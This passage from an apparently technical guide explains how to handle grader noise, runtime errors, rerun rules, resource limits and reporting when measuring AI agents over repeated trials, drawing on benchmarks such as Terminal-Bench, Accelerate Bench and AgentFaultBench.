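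The flip rate is especially sensitive to grading errors. Suppose an agent behaves identically in 20 trials of every task and the grader mislabels each trial with a probability of 1%. At least one label will then differ in about 18% of cells. That is about the flip rate of the most stable model in Larsen's experiment, so his grader needs to be checked before his results can count as evidence about the models.

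Larsen's data allow such a check, because for some requests all five responses at temperature 0 were identical to the last character. Any difference between their labels must come from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. Grader noise therefore explains at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. The number could be higher, since the check covers only requests with five identical responses. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise.

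Two graders can also apply the same definitions differently. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the four models. The graders agreed on 89.1% of them, but they would have agreed on about 71% by chance because both called most responses refusals, so Cohen's kappa was 0.62. Changing the grader moved the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.3% to 32% on the same responses.

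When Larsen kept only the responses on which both graders agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He rightly warns that the difference does not measure grader noise alone. The graders tend to disagree about borderline responses, and a model that responds inconsistently produces many of those, so the filter also removes real variation. It also leaves fewer responses per request, which by itself lowers the flip rate. The remaining 17.5% is good evidence that the models' behaviour varied, though both graders could share some errors.

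Finer classes are usually harder to assign. ComponentBench picked 20 failed trials, wrote an explanation of each and asked another model to look for mistakes in the explanations. The reviewer changed the category of five. In one kind of correction, an agent that seemed to be adjusting a control imprecisely had been moving it steadily in the wrong direction. These judgements did not affect the programmatic check of whether each task had succeeded.

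Testers can measure grader noise directly by saving the full record of each trial and grading a sample of the records several times. This costs much less than running new trials, and any disagreement between the grades cannot come from the agent. If the environment logs its own state, a program can often assign the most important classes without a model's judgement. Asif and colleagues use such evidence first. If the log shows that an agent shared a restricted file, the trial counts as unsafe even if the agent's written reply was cautious.

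## Runtime errors and the choice of denominator

Some trials end in a runtime error, such as a crash, a timeout or a lost connection, before anyone can grade them. Suppose a tester launches 20 trials of the Paginator task. Twelve succeed, four fail the unit tests, and four end in runtime errors. The agent's success rate is 75% if the denominator is the number of scored trials (12 of 16), and 60% if it is the number of launched trials (12 of 20).

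An error rate of 20% is not unusual. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed why agents failed on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks carried out by typing commands in a terminal. They first had to filter out about 27% of the trials because of infrastructure errors.

### What went wrong, and when

The right treatment of an error depends on its cause and on the moment it struck.

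| Kind of error | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Setup failure before the agent acts | The test environment never starts | Rerun the trial |
| Provider or network failure during the trial | The model's server stops answering | Rerun or resume the trial |
| Crash that the agent causes | The agent's program uses up the memory | Count a failure |
| Exhausted time or tokens | The limit passes while the agent is still working | Grade what the agent left behind |
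| Grader failure after the trial | The test program crashes | Grade the saved result again |

The agent cannot cause a setup failure, so a rerun gives it no unfair advantage. An error in the middle of a trial needs more scrutiny, because the agent's choices may have made it more likely. A tester can ask whether a different agent would have met the same error in the same trial. It would have if a password had expired, but not if the first agent had written a program that filled the memory.

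Grader failures are the easiest to repair, since regrading saved work needs no new trial. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents eight hours to make a scientific program run faster, and then a separate grader checks and times the result. The researchers graded 173 finished programs twice more. Ten passed once and failed once. Seven of these had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run on one occasion. A single grading would have recorded some of these ten as failures of the agent.

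Some grader failures produce no error message. In one task of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a fault in the environment left the grader without a correct answer to compare with, and it passed outputs it should have rejected. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the task, its pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. Counting error messages would not have revealed the fault, but reading a sample of the successful trials might have.

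### Cases that are hard to classify

Memory crashes often result from both the memory limit and the agent's approach to the task. Testers usually run each trial in a container, an isolated software environment with its own memory limit, and the system kills a container that exceeds the limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing many Python packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

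A memory crash may be due to the limit or to the agent's choice of method. It is an ordinary failure if the limit is a deliberate part of the task, but weak evidence about the agent if the limit is so tight that even a correct solution barely fits. Buchanan and colleagues therefore checked whether a known correct solution and the grader could run within each task's limits. Where these could not run reliably, the researchers raised the limits, generally to at least 1.5 times what the solution and grader needed. With that margin, a tester has better grounds for counting a memory crash against the agent.

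The setup can also mislead an agent. In one Accelerate Bench task, an agent had sped up a fluid simulation by splitting the work among several processor cores. By default, the program detected all 192 processors of the host machine, started far too many threads and ran for 11 minutes. With four threads, the number of cores the task allowed, it took 1.5 seconds. A timeout here would be partly the agent's fault, because an experienced engineer would have checked the allocation, but the container also reported processors that the program could not use.

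An agent can break its own environment too. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have full administrator rights to repair servers, storage systems and networks. Such an agent might change a firewall setting and cut its own connection to the server. The log would then show a lost connection, just as it would after a genuine network fault.

A tester who reruns every trial that loses its connection would reward an agent for cutting its own. Suppose that out of 100 attempts an agent repairs the server in 50, fails in 25 and cuts its own connection in 25. If the tester reruns the lost trials until they can all be graded, the success rate will tend towards 50/75, or 67%, although the agent succeeds in only half of its attempts. Gao and colleagues score a missing attempt as zero, which removes this reward but also penalises an agent when the network was at fault. Evidence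 from outside the trial can help to identify the cause. If other trials on the same network lost their connections in the same minute, the agent probably did not cause the fault.

Timeouts are hard for a different reason, because the agent may have finished the task without stopping. Buchanan and colleagues graded the state that each timed-out agent left behind, and 11.8% of these trials passed. At that rate, if 40 of 100 trials time out, counting all 40 as failures would lower the success rate by almost five points. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as wrong answers. InfraBench uses the more informative method of freezing the environment when time runs out, typically after 30 minutes, and passing it to the grader. A separate count of timeouts is still useful, because an agent that keeps working on a finished task costs money and may undo its work.

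A model provider can also stop a trial on purpose. On three of the 32 tasks in Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety classifiers flagged Claude Opus 5.5's sessions as cybersecurity or biology content and stopped the model. The agent's harness, Claude Code, normally hands such a request to another Claude model, but the researchers' gateway sent every request to the model under test, so the three trials ended. The agent's average score (the share of running time it saved) is 59.4% if these tasks count as zeros and 65.6% if only the other 29 tasks are counted.

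Evaluators score such cases differently. Liu and colleagues report that one organisation scores a trial completed by a fallback model like any other, while another publishes two results, one that includes the fallback model's work and one that counts those tasks as failures. Scoring these trials as zero measures the model on its own behind this gateway. A customer who uses Claude Code normally would get the fallback model's work, so neither 59.4% nor 65.6% applies to that customer.

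### Counting, excluding and rerunning

Counting every error as a failure gives the success rate over all launched trials. This rate reflects what users experience, since someone who asks for a program to be repaired doesn't get it if the run crashes, whatever the cause. It suits comparisons of complete services, where reliable servers are part of what the customer pays for. It is misleading when the errors come from the tester's own setup, such as an expired password or an overloaded machine, because those faults won't affect the agent's future users.

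Excluding errors gives the success rate over scored trials, which can estimate how often the agent succeeds when everything around it works. If the errors struck at random, the scored trials are a random sample of the launched ones, and the estimate loses only some precision. The estimate is unsound if trials that were going badly were more likely to end in an error.

This bias can be large when the errors are timeouts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed trials had timed out, but the share ranged from 68% with the harness Claude Code to 18% with Gemini CLI. If two agents with these timeout shares each succeeded in 50 of 100 trials, excluding timeouts would raise the first agent's score to 50 out of 66, or 76%, and the second's to 50 out of 91, or 55%, creating a gap of 21 points.

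Rerunning replaces each error with a new trial until every planned trial has a grade, which keeps the number of graded trials the same for every task. But within a single cell, rerunning has the same bias as exclusion, because a replacement also counts only if it finishes without an error. If the agent tends to crash on trials it would otherwise have failed, but not on trials it would have passed, the graded replacements will also contain too many successes.

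Rerunning crashed trials has an advantage when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a tester launches 100 trials of short tasks, on which the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and 100 trials of long tasks, on which it succeeds 30% of the time. Its true average is 60%. A new harness doesn't affect the agent's ability, but it uses more memory, and half of the long trials now crash, regardless of how they would have ended. The tester records 90 successes on the short tasks and 15 on the long ones.

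| Treatment of the 50 crashes | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 105/200 | 52.5% |
| Exclude | 105/150 | 70% |
| Rerun until graded | 120/200 | 60% |

Excluding the crashed trials makes the new harness look ten points better than the old one, because most of the excluded trials are hard. Counting the crashes as failures makes it look 7.5 points worse, which is the difference users would notice if they ran it with the same amount of memory. Rerunning the crashed trials recovers the true average, as would calculating each task's success rate from its scored trials and averaging those rates.

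This remedy works only because the crashes in the example were unrelated to how each trial was going. In the Bayesian network task, the two might be closely related. Suppose an agent chooses the heavy installation in half its trials, all of which crash, and the lean method in the other half, where it succeeds 80% of the time. Its success rate over all launched trials is 40%. Rerunning the crashes until every trial has a grade gives 80%, which is the success rate of the lean method alone, because trials with the heavy installation never reach the grader.

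Long trials are also more likely to hit a random fault. If a provider's connection fails with a probability of 5% in each hour, a one-hour trial finishes without a fault 95% of the time and an eight-hour trial 66% of the time. Rerunning interrupted trials therefore over-represents those in which the agent finished quickly. This lowers the measured success rate if the agent tends to succeed when it works longer, and raises it if the agent mainly works longer when it is stuck.

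### Limits on what the missing trials could change

A tester who doesn't know how the missing trials would have ended can calculate how much they could matter. With S successes, F failures and E missing outcomes among N launched trials, the share of successes in a complete set must lie between

S/N (every missing trial fails) and (S + E)/N (every missing trial succeeds).

In the example at the start, the limits are 12/20 and 16/20, or 60% and 80%. They differ by the error rate, E/N, so launching more trials at the same error rate does not narrow the gap.

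Classifying the crashes more accurately narrows the range of possible success rates. If the log shows that the agent caused one of the four crashes, that trial counts as a failure and three outcomes remain missing. The upper limit then falls to 15/20, or 75%.

These limits describe the 20 trials and leave out chance variation. To include it, the tester can take the lower end of the Wilson interval for 12 successes in 20 and the upper end of the interval for 16 in 20, which gives 39% to 92%. The Wilson interval for the complete set would lie within this range whatever the four missing outcomes were. The Wilson interval for the 16 scored trials is narrower, at 51% to 90%, because it assumes that the errors occurred at random.

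In a comparison of two prompts, the least favourable case for the new prompt combines its lower limit with the old prompt's upper limit. Suppose the old prompt had ten successes, ten failures and no errors in 20 trials. The new prompt, with limits of 60% and 80%, is then ahead by 10 to 30 points in these trials, and the errors cannot reverse the order. If four of the old prompt's ten failures were errors instead, its limits would be 50% and 70%, and the new prompt could be anywhere from 10 points behind to 30 points ahead.

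Such limits are too pessimistic, since it is very unlikely that every missing trial would have succeeded under one condition and failed under the other. With an error rate like Terminal-Bench's 27%, they are also too wide to settle most questions. A tester can then work out how the missing trials would have had to end to change the conclusion. In Accelerate Bench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 67.4%, eight points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored zero on three tasks that the provider stopped. To draw level, Opus 5.5 would have had to cut running time on those tasks by about 85% on average, equivalent to making each program nearly seven times as fast. It managed at least a fivefold speedup on about a third of the 32 tasks, so this was possible but not likely.

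When errors are rare, the limits can be close to the measured result. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents gain from skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a type of work. Across 9,396 trials with 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Runtime errors made up 0.6% of the trials without skills and 1.0% of those with them, and the researchers scored them all as zero. The gain would range from about 16.0 points, if only the errored trials without skills had passed, to about 17.6, if only those with skills had.

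Even when the overall error rate is tiny, a single cell or agent can have a high one. The percentages in SkillsBench imply that about 51 of its 78 runtime errors came from one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the OpenHands harness, where they ended 9.8% of the trials. That agent fully solved 38.3% of its selected trials. Excluding the trials that ended in errors would raise the figure to 42.5% and move the agent up four places in the paper's table of outcomes, so readers comparing individual agents need each agent's error rate.

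### Rules for reruns

The 0.6% and 1.0% in SkillsBench cover only the trials that were kept after reruns. SkillsBench reran trials that had no score or had hit a provider's rate limit, and it kept a timed-out trial only if no properly graded replacement was available. An agent could therefore get another attempt after timing out, but not after finishing with a wrong answer. Of the 78 runtime errors that remained, 72 were commands that had exceeded their own time limit. The calculation above shows that these 78 errors could hardly affect the gain from skills, but it does not cover the errors that reruns had already removed.

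Liu and colleagues published a much fuller account. For version 1.0 of their benchmark, they tested eight agents three times on each of the 32 tasks. This required 768 scored trials, and they launched far more than that to get them.

| What happened to the trial | Trials |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| Connection to the model failed even after retries | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancelled the trial | 108 |
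| Infrastructure caused a runtime error | 18 |
| Error of unknown cause | 4 |
| Grader failed or its result was missing | 4 |
| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 |
| Replaced by its own continuation | 13 |

The errors in rows two to six add up to 349 of 1,195 trials, or 29%. The most common cause by far was the connection to the model, which an outside tester cannot control. The researchers scored memory crashes and timeouts as the agent's failures and did not rerun them.

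The 65 valid but unused trials could have let the researchers pick good results. They prevented this with a rule that used only the trials' status and completion times, not their scores. Version 1.1 has a stricter rule, which fixes the replacement for an interrupted trial in advance and uses the replacement's result whatever it is. Without such a rule, a team disappointed by a score can nearly always find a slow server or a strange log entry that seems to justify another attempt.

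In version 1.0, the researchers sometimes resumed an interrupted trial instead of starting again. The agent kept the record of its earlier work, which avoids the bias against long trials described above. But it got a fresh eight hours instead of the time it had left. In an earlier set of 842 trials that included 91 such continuations, ten agents worked for more than eight hours in total. The median was only 2.9 hours, so the extra time probably made little difference in most cases. Giving resumed agents only their remaining time would have kept the time limit the same for every trial.

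### When resource settings change the score

Error rates and success rates can both depend on how strictly the test system enforces resource limits, which testers rarely report. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its containers. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

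The company then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict limit (1x) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows three of these settings.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the noise |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to about 3x, the extra resources mainly prevented errors. Errors fell by 3.7 points, while the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Anthropic concludes that most trials that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. The significance test is weak support for this, because it may not rule out a gain of 2 points, which would mean that about half of the rescued trials succeeded. Anthropic has better evidence from the trials themselves, where most agents that hit the limit had not been on the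 way to a correct solution.

Above 3x, the extra resources began to help the agent solve tasks. The error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Trials that no longer crashed can account for at most 1.6 points of that gain. Unless it is due to chance, the rest must come from trials that would have finished but failed under the tighter limit. With more memory, agents could install large packages or run demanding tests that had not been practical before.

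The agent's success rate p was itself different under the looser limit, so no choice of denominator could have removed this effect. The resource limit is part of the condition, like the prompt or the temperature. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts for each task: the resources guaranteed to the container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief peaks and narrow enough that scores at both ends agree within the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the company considers a ceiling of 3x reasonable.

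The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points, with ten trials on each of 227 problems. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan and colleagues compared two harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2. At the standard limits, Codex led by about 20 points with GPT-5.4 and by about 30 with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed with GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points with GPT-5.4 mini, so most of Codex's lead had come from speed. Excluding the timeouts at the standard limits would have hidden that difference in speed, and counting them as failures without reporting them would have made slowness look like a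 lack of ability.

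## How to report a set of repeated trials

The experiment below is fictional, but its size is typical. A developer tests a new prompt for a coding agent on the Paginator task, running 20 trials with the old prompt (the baseline) and 20 with the new one (the treatment). The trials alternate between the prompts over one afternoon, and the developer doesn't rerun any of them.

| Outcome | Baseline | Treatment |
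|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 | 13 |
| Wrong result | 6 | 2 |
| Refusal | 3 | 1 |
| Infrastructure error | 2 | 4 |
| Launched trials | 20 | 20 |
| Scored trials | 18 | 16 |

The next table gives the success rates with both denominators. Each rate has a 95% Wilson interval, and each difference has Newcombe's interval for independent samples.

| Denominator | Baseline | Treatment | Difference in points |
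|---|---|---|---|
| Launched trials | 45% (26% to 66%) | 65% (43% to 82%) | 20 (−10 to 46) |
| Scored trials | 50% (29% to 71%) | 81% (57% to 93%) | 31 (−1 to 55) |

The developer chose the number of launched trials as the main denominator before starting. That number, 20, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about which errors to exclude. It is not ideal, because it includes infrastructure errors, which are weak evidence about the agent.

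The outcomes of the six trials that ended in errors are unknown. If both missing baseline trials had succeeded and all four missing treatment trials had failed, the new prompt would lead by 10 points. In the opposite case, it would lead by 40 points. The new prompt therefore leads in these 40 trials whatever the missing outcomes would have been, though its lead could still be due to chance. The four treatment errors and two baseline errors are also no evidence that the new prompt causes errors, since a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in three if both prompts had the same error rate.

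### One claim the data support and three they do not

The data support this sentence: "On the Paginator task, the agent succeeded in 13 of 20 launched trials with the new prompt and 9 of 20 with the old one, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval −10 to 46)." A careful developer would add that four trials with the new prompt and two with the old one ended in infrastructure errors.

If an old and a new prompt are each run 20 times and the new one succeeds four more times, the results do not support the claim that the new prompt raises the success rate. If both prompts had a true success rate of 55%, their results would differ by four or more successes about a quarter of the time.

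The results also do not support the claim that "the new prompt makes no difference". The interval includes zero, but it also includes a gain of 46 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which explains how large an evaluation of a compressed model needs to be, rules out reporting a non-significant difference as equivalence.

The third unsupported claim is "the new prompt makes the agent better at programming". The experiment covers only one task.

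The changes in the other classes are no more conclusive. Wrong results fell from six to two, and the interval for the change runs from a fall of 43 percentage points to a rise of 5. Refusals fell from three to one, with an interval from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 11.

### Which further trials would help

The developer's easiest next step is to read the logs of the six errors and grade any finished work that the agent left behind. This would narrow the range of 10 to 40 points without new trials.

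The developer needs about 94 trials per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting that the prompt helps on this task, if the true rates are 45% and 65%. The developer should analyse these trials separately from the first ones, because the encouraging first result was the reason for running them.

Most developers want a prompt that works on many tasks, so they would learn more by running 188 trials across 94 other tasks, with each prompt tried once per task. On the Paginator task alone, 188 trials give a margin of about ±14 points for the difference between the prompts. If the 94 tasks vary like those in the earlier 50-task example, the margin for the average gain is about ±7.5 points, and it applies to tasks of that kind in general.

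### What to fix before the first trial

A plan for this experiment would fit on half a page. It would state:

- the number of trials per prompt and the order in which they run
- the outcome classes, with a rule for trials that fit two of them
- the evidence that makes an error an infrastructure error, and whether such trials get a rerun
- the main denominator
- when the experiment stops, which here is after 40 trials whatever the results.

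If the plan leaves a decision open, the developer makes it after seeing the results. Suppose the developer makes the scored trials the main result because they give the larger gain. The interval then runs from −1 to 55 points and only just includes zero. The developer next rechecks the baseline's two errors and decides that the agent caused one of them, so that trial now counts as a scored failure. The baseline falls to 9 of 19, the gain grows to 34 points, and the interval runs from 2 to 57. Two arguable decisions have made an inconclusive result significant, although the trials themselves are the same.

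Even honest researchers read the log of a disappointing trial more closely than the log of a pleasing one, and a close reading often finds something odd. One protection against this bias is to have someone who doesn't know which prompt a trial used classify its error. Another is to save the plan with a timestamp, for example in the project's version history.

Plans sometimes have to change because a grader turns out to be faulty or a time limit too short. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, advises evaluators to record each change to a protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the change comes after the first results, the developer can report both the planned analysis and the new one.

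### Stopping at a good result and publishing the best one

Suppose a team runs trials until the first success and then reports its success rate. If the first success comes on trial N, the reported rate is 1/N. For an agent with success rate p, the average reported rate is

−p × ln(p)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.3, this is 0.3 × 1.204/0.7 = 0.52, so an agent that succeeds in 30% of trials appears on average to succeed in 52%. The last column of the table is for a team that runs five trials and publishes only the best.

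| True success rate | Average reported rate when stopping at the first success | Chance that the best of five trials is a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 41% |
| 30% | 52% | 83% |
| 50% | 69% | 97% |

The last column is pass@5, which is a legitimate measure if the team calls it that. "The agent solved the task in one of five attempts" is accurate. Showing a video of the successful attempt without mentioning the other four is misleading.

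Larger sets don't remove the problem. If a team runs five sets of ten trials of an agent with p = 0.5 and publishes the best set, that set will have 6.8 successes on average and seven or more about 61% of the time.

In a comparison, checking the p-value as results arrive raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the two conditions are identical, and a team tests for a difference after every 20 trials per condition, up to 100, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. By the usual normal approximation, its chance of a false alarm is about 14%, not 5%. If the developer with the new prompt had planned just one extra test, adding another 20 trials per condition whenever the first 20 fell short of significance and then testing all 40, the chance would be about 8%.

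Looking at the results early is harmless if the analysis allows for it. In 1977 Stuart Pocock, a medical statistician, proposed that a team planning several looks should use the same stricter p-value threshold at each one. For five looks, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

### What a reader needs to check the result

| The report should give | so that a reader can check |
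|---|---|
| The count of every outcome class in every cell | Both denominators and every interval |
| Exact versions of the model, harness, prompt and tools, with dates and times | Whether all trials of a cell shared one condition |
| Memory, processor, time and token limits | Whether a tight limit caused the failures |
| Every error, rerun and discarded trial, with the reason | Whether the reruns favoured one condition |
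| The raw logs and the files that the grader saw | Whether the labels are right |
| The original plan and any departure from it | Which choices came after the results |

The counts are the most useful item to publish and take almost no effort to include. A reader who learns only that the success rate rose from 50% to 81% cannot tell that six trials are missing, or that the difference is 20 points when all launched trials are counted.

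Logs are harder to share because they can contain passwords or customers' data, and publishing them can leak test answers into the training data of future models. A tester can remove the secrets or show the logs only to an independent reviewer. Sharing logs can be very useful, because they reveal failures that don't show up in the scores. Researchers at Princeton used a language model to check agents' full records on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, for broken rules. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the most common violations, for every model, were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

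### How AgentFaultBench handles unknown outcomes

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies several of these rules in an experiment. Agents work in an isolated installation of GitLab, a service for managing software projects, where they must file an issue and write a report. The test system injects faults, such as a rate limit that blocks requests for five seconds. An agent that tries to finish before completing the required steps can get one more turn, with either advice about the remaining steps or a neutral reminder. Gupta compares how often agents complete the whole task after each message.

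Gupta's study counts all 1,944 planned trials, which is slightly stricter than counting only launched trials because it includes any that never started. Infrastructure problems interrupted 61 trials, and four others were ambiguous. Gupta treats all 65 as unknown and gives the smallest and largest differences they could produce. The table counts pairs of trials that match in everything except the message.

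| Model | Pairs with known results | Advice better / worse | Difference in points | Limits over all 216 planned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 | 2 / 20 | −8.3 | −8.3 to −8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 | 8 / 8 | 0.0 | −3.2 to 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 188 | 3 / 1 | 1.1 | −4.6 to 11.1 |

For GPT-4.1, the 28 pairs with an unknown result could matter far more than the four in which the messages led to different results. A report that dropped the unknown pairs would have given a gain of 1.1 points without showing this.

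As Gupta points out, the limits do not account for chance, so the effect of −8.3 points for GPT-4o mini is uncertain even with no results missing. A sign-flip test on the nine tasks gives a p-value of 0.016. But the tasks come from only three families of incident, and a test that treats each family as one unit gives 0.25, the lowest value possible with three units. The evidence that advice lowered GPT-4o mini's score is therefore fairly good for these nine tasks but very weak for other kinds of incident.

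Gupta also publishes the resource limits, including 16 model calls and 180 seconds per worker, and states that no outcome was rerun or removed to favour advice. Gupta fixed the configuration before collecting data but acknowledges choosing this study as the main one after reviewing several experiments. The choice doesn't look self-serving, because the study's clearest result counts against advice, but it makes the p-value of 0.016 weaker evidence than it would be for a comparison named in advance.

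### Why a hosted model can change between batches

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the weights and software unchanged for years, but a customer of a hosted model sends requests to a model name, and the provider decides which weights and software process them.

A model's name may be an alias that the provider moves to a newer version. Dated versions are safer, and Gupta used them, including GPT-4o mini of 18 July 2024. But the date may not cover the serving software, the arithmetic precision, the default settings or the safety filters in front of the model. The provider may change any of these to save money, repair a fault or block misuse, and customers may not hear about it. Gupta randomised the order of the trials but notes that this cannot control for unobserved changes by the provider.

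A tester can record the time of each request and the model version that the provider returns with each reply. Some testers also repeat a few baseline trials in every new batch, but this check is weak. Newcombe's interval for two sets of ten trials can be 70 percentage points wide, so the check would detect only a very large change. Interleaving the conditions protects a comparison much better, though it can't keep an old success rate up to date.

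*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes giving results an expiry date. Each agent that a bank or other financial firm deploys would have a standard profile identifying the model and its version, the harness, the tools, the agent's access rights, the hosting platform, the person or team responsible, and when this configuration was in force. The profile would also state minimum levels of performance, how long the claim holds and which changes void it. A change may void the whole profile, require a partial retest or have no effect.

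The draft also separates evidence by who produced it. At the first level the firm asserts the claim from its own records, at the second it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. So the same counts can deserve different degrees of trust. A failed safety minimum blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high, so good trials don't cancel out dangerous ones.

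Expiry rules prevent firms from relying on outdated results, but they also require more testing. If a model update voids a profile that reports a rate of unsafe acts below 1% on some task, the firm may need another 299 trials with no unsafe acts to make that claim again.

### What the NIST draft asks for

The main official guidance in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its practices are voluntary and also cover agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In July, NAAIMES was still referring evaluators to that draft.

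*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with benchmark scores and keeping claims within what the benchmark covers. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft lists the number of trials per test item among the settings an evaluator chooses, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It distinguishes variation due to the model's sampling from variation due to the choice of test items. It also suggests reporting results for each item and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

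Rabanser and the other Princeton researchers want repeated trials to be required, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. They ask evaluators to publish the variance of each task's results across trials and not to present the result of a single run as proof of a reliable capability.

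Whether to add tasks or repeats depends on the claim. NIST's trade-off suits estimates of average success, where extra tasks usually help more than repeats. For claims about reliability, the Princeton researchers are right to require repeats. Five trials per task are enough to compare two agents' consistency over a large benchmark, but they will often miss an occasional failure on a particular task.

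### The objection from cost

Many developers would object that they can't afford this many trials. The example's 188 trials, 94 for each prompt, would cost about $15 at the $0.08 per trial that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured for their cheapest setup, and about $350 at their $1.86 for Claude Code. A developer who tests one prompt edit a month can afford that, but one who tests ten a day probably can't. On a benchmark like Accelerate Bench, where a trial can last eight hours, 188 trials could take 1,500 hours of machine time. NAAIMES tells evaluators to balance statistical power against the budget, and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

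A small budget is a good reason to run few trials, but it doesn't make those trials more informative. A developer who can afford only five trials for each of two prompts can publish all ten outcomes and say that the comparison is inconclusive. Those outcomes may be enough evidence for a low-stakes, reversible decision, such as which prompt to try next.

Sequential designs save trials because the tester stops as soon as the results meet a rule fixed in advance. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent succeeds 70% of the time on a task or only 50%. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The team stops and accepts 70% if the ratio reaches 16, or 50% if it falls to 0.21. Starting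 from 1, nine successes or four failures in a row would end the test.

These limits keep the chance of wrongly accepting a 70% success rate at about 5% and the chance of wrongly accepting a 50% success rate at about 20%. The test takes roughly 15 to 30 trials on average, depending on the agent's true success rate, while a fixed design with the same error rates takes about 37. The test saves the most trials when the agent is clearly good or clearly bad.

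*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a Bayesian version of this idea, optimal stopping, to evaluations of language models. According to the paper, each task in a large benchmark can have hundreds or thousands of test items, each repeated several times, which may be more computation than the statistical conclusions require.

The trials in a sequential design have to run one after another or in small batches, so a team that could have run 40 at once overnight saves money but loses time. The test is also designed to decide between two rates, and it doesn't measure the agent's actual rate well. An agent that reaches the upper limit with nine straight successes has an observed success rate of 100%, but an ordinary Wilson interval for nine out of nine doesn't account for the streak having ended the test. A report on such a test should therefore give the stopping rule and the decision first, and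 any interval it includes should be one designed for sequential data.
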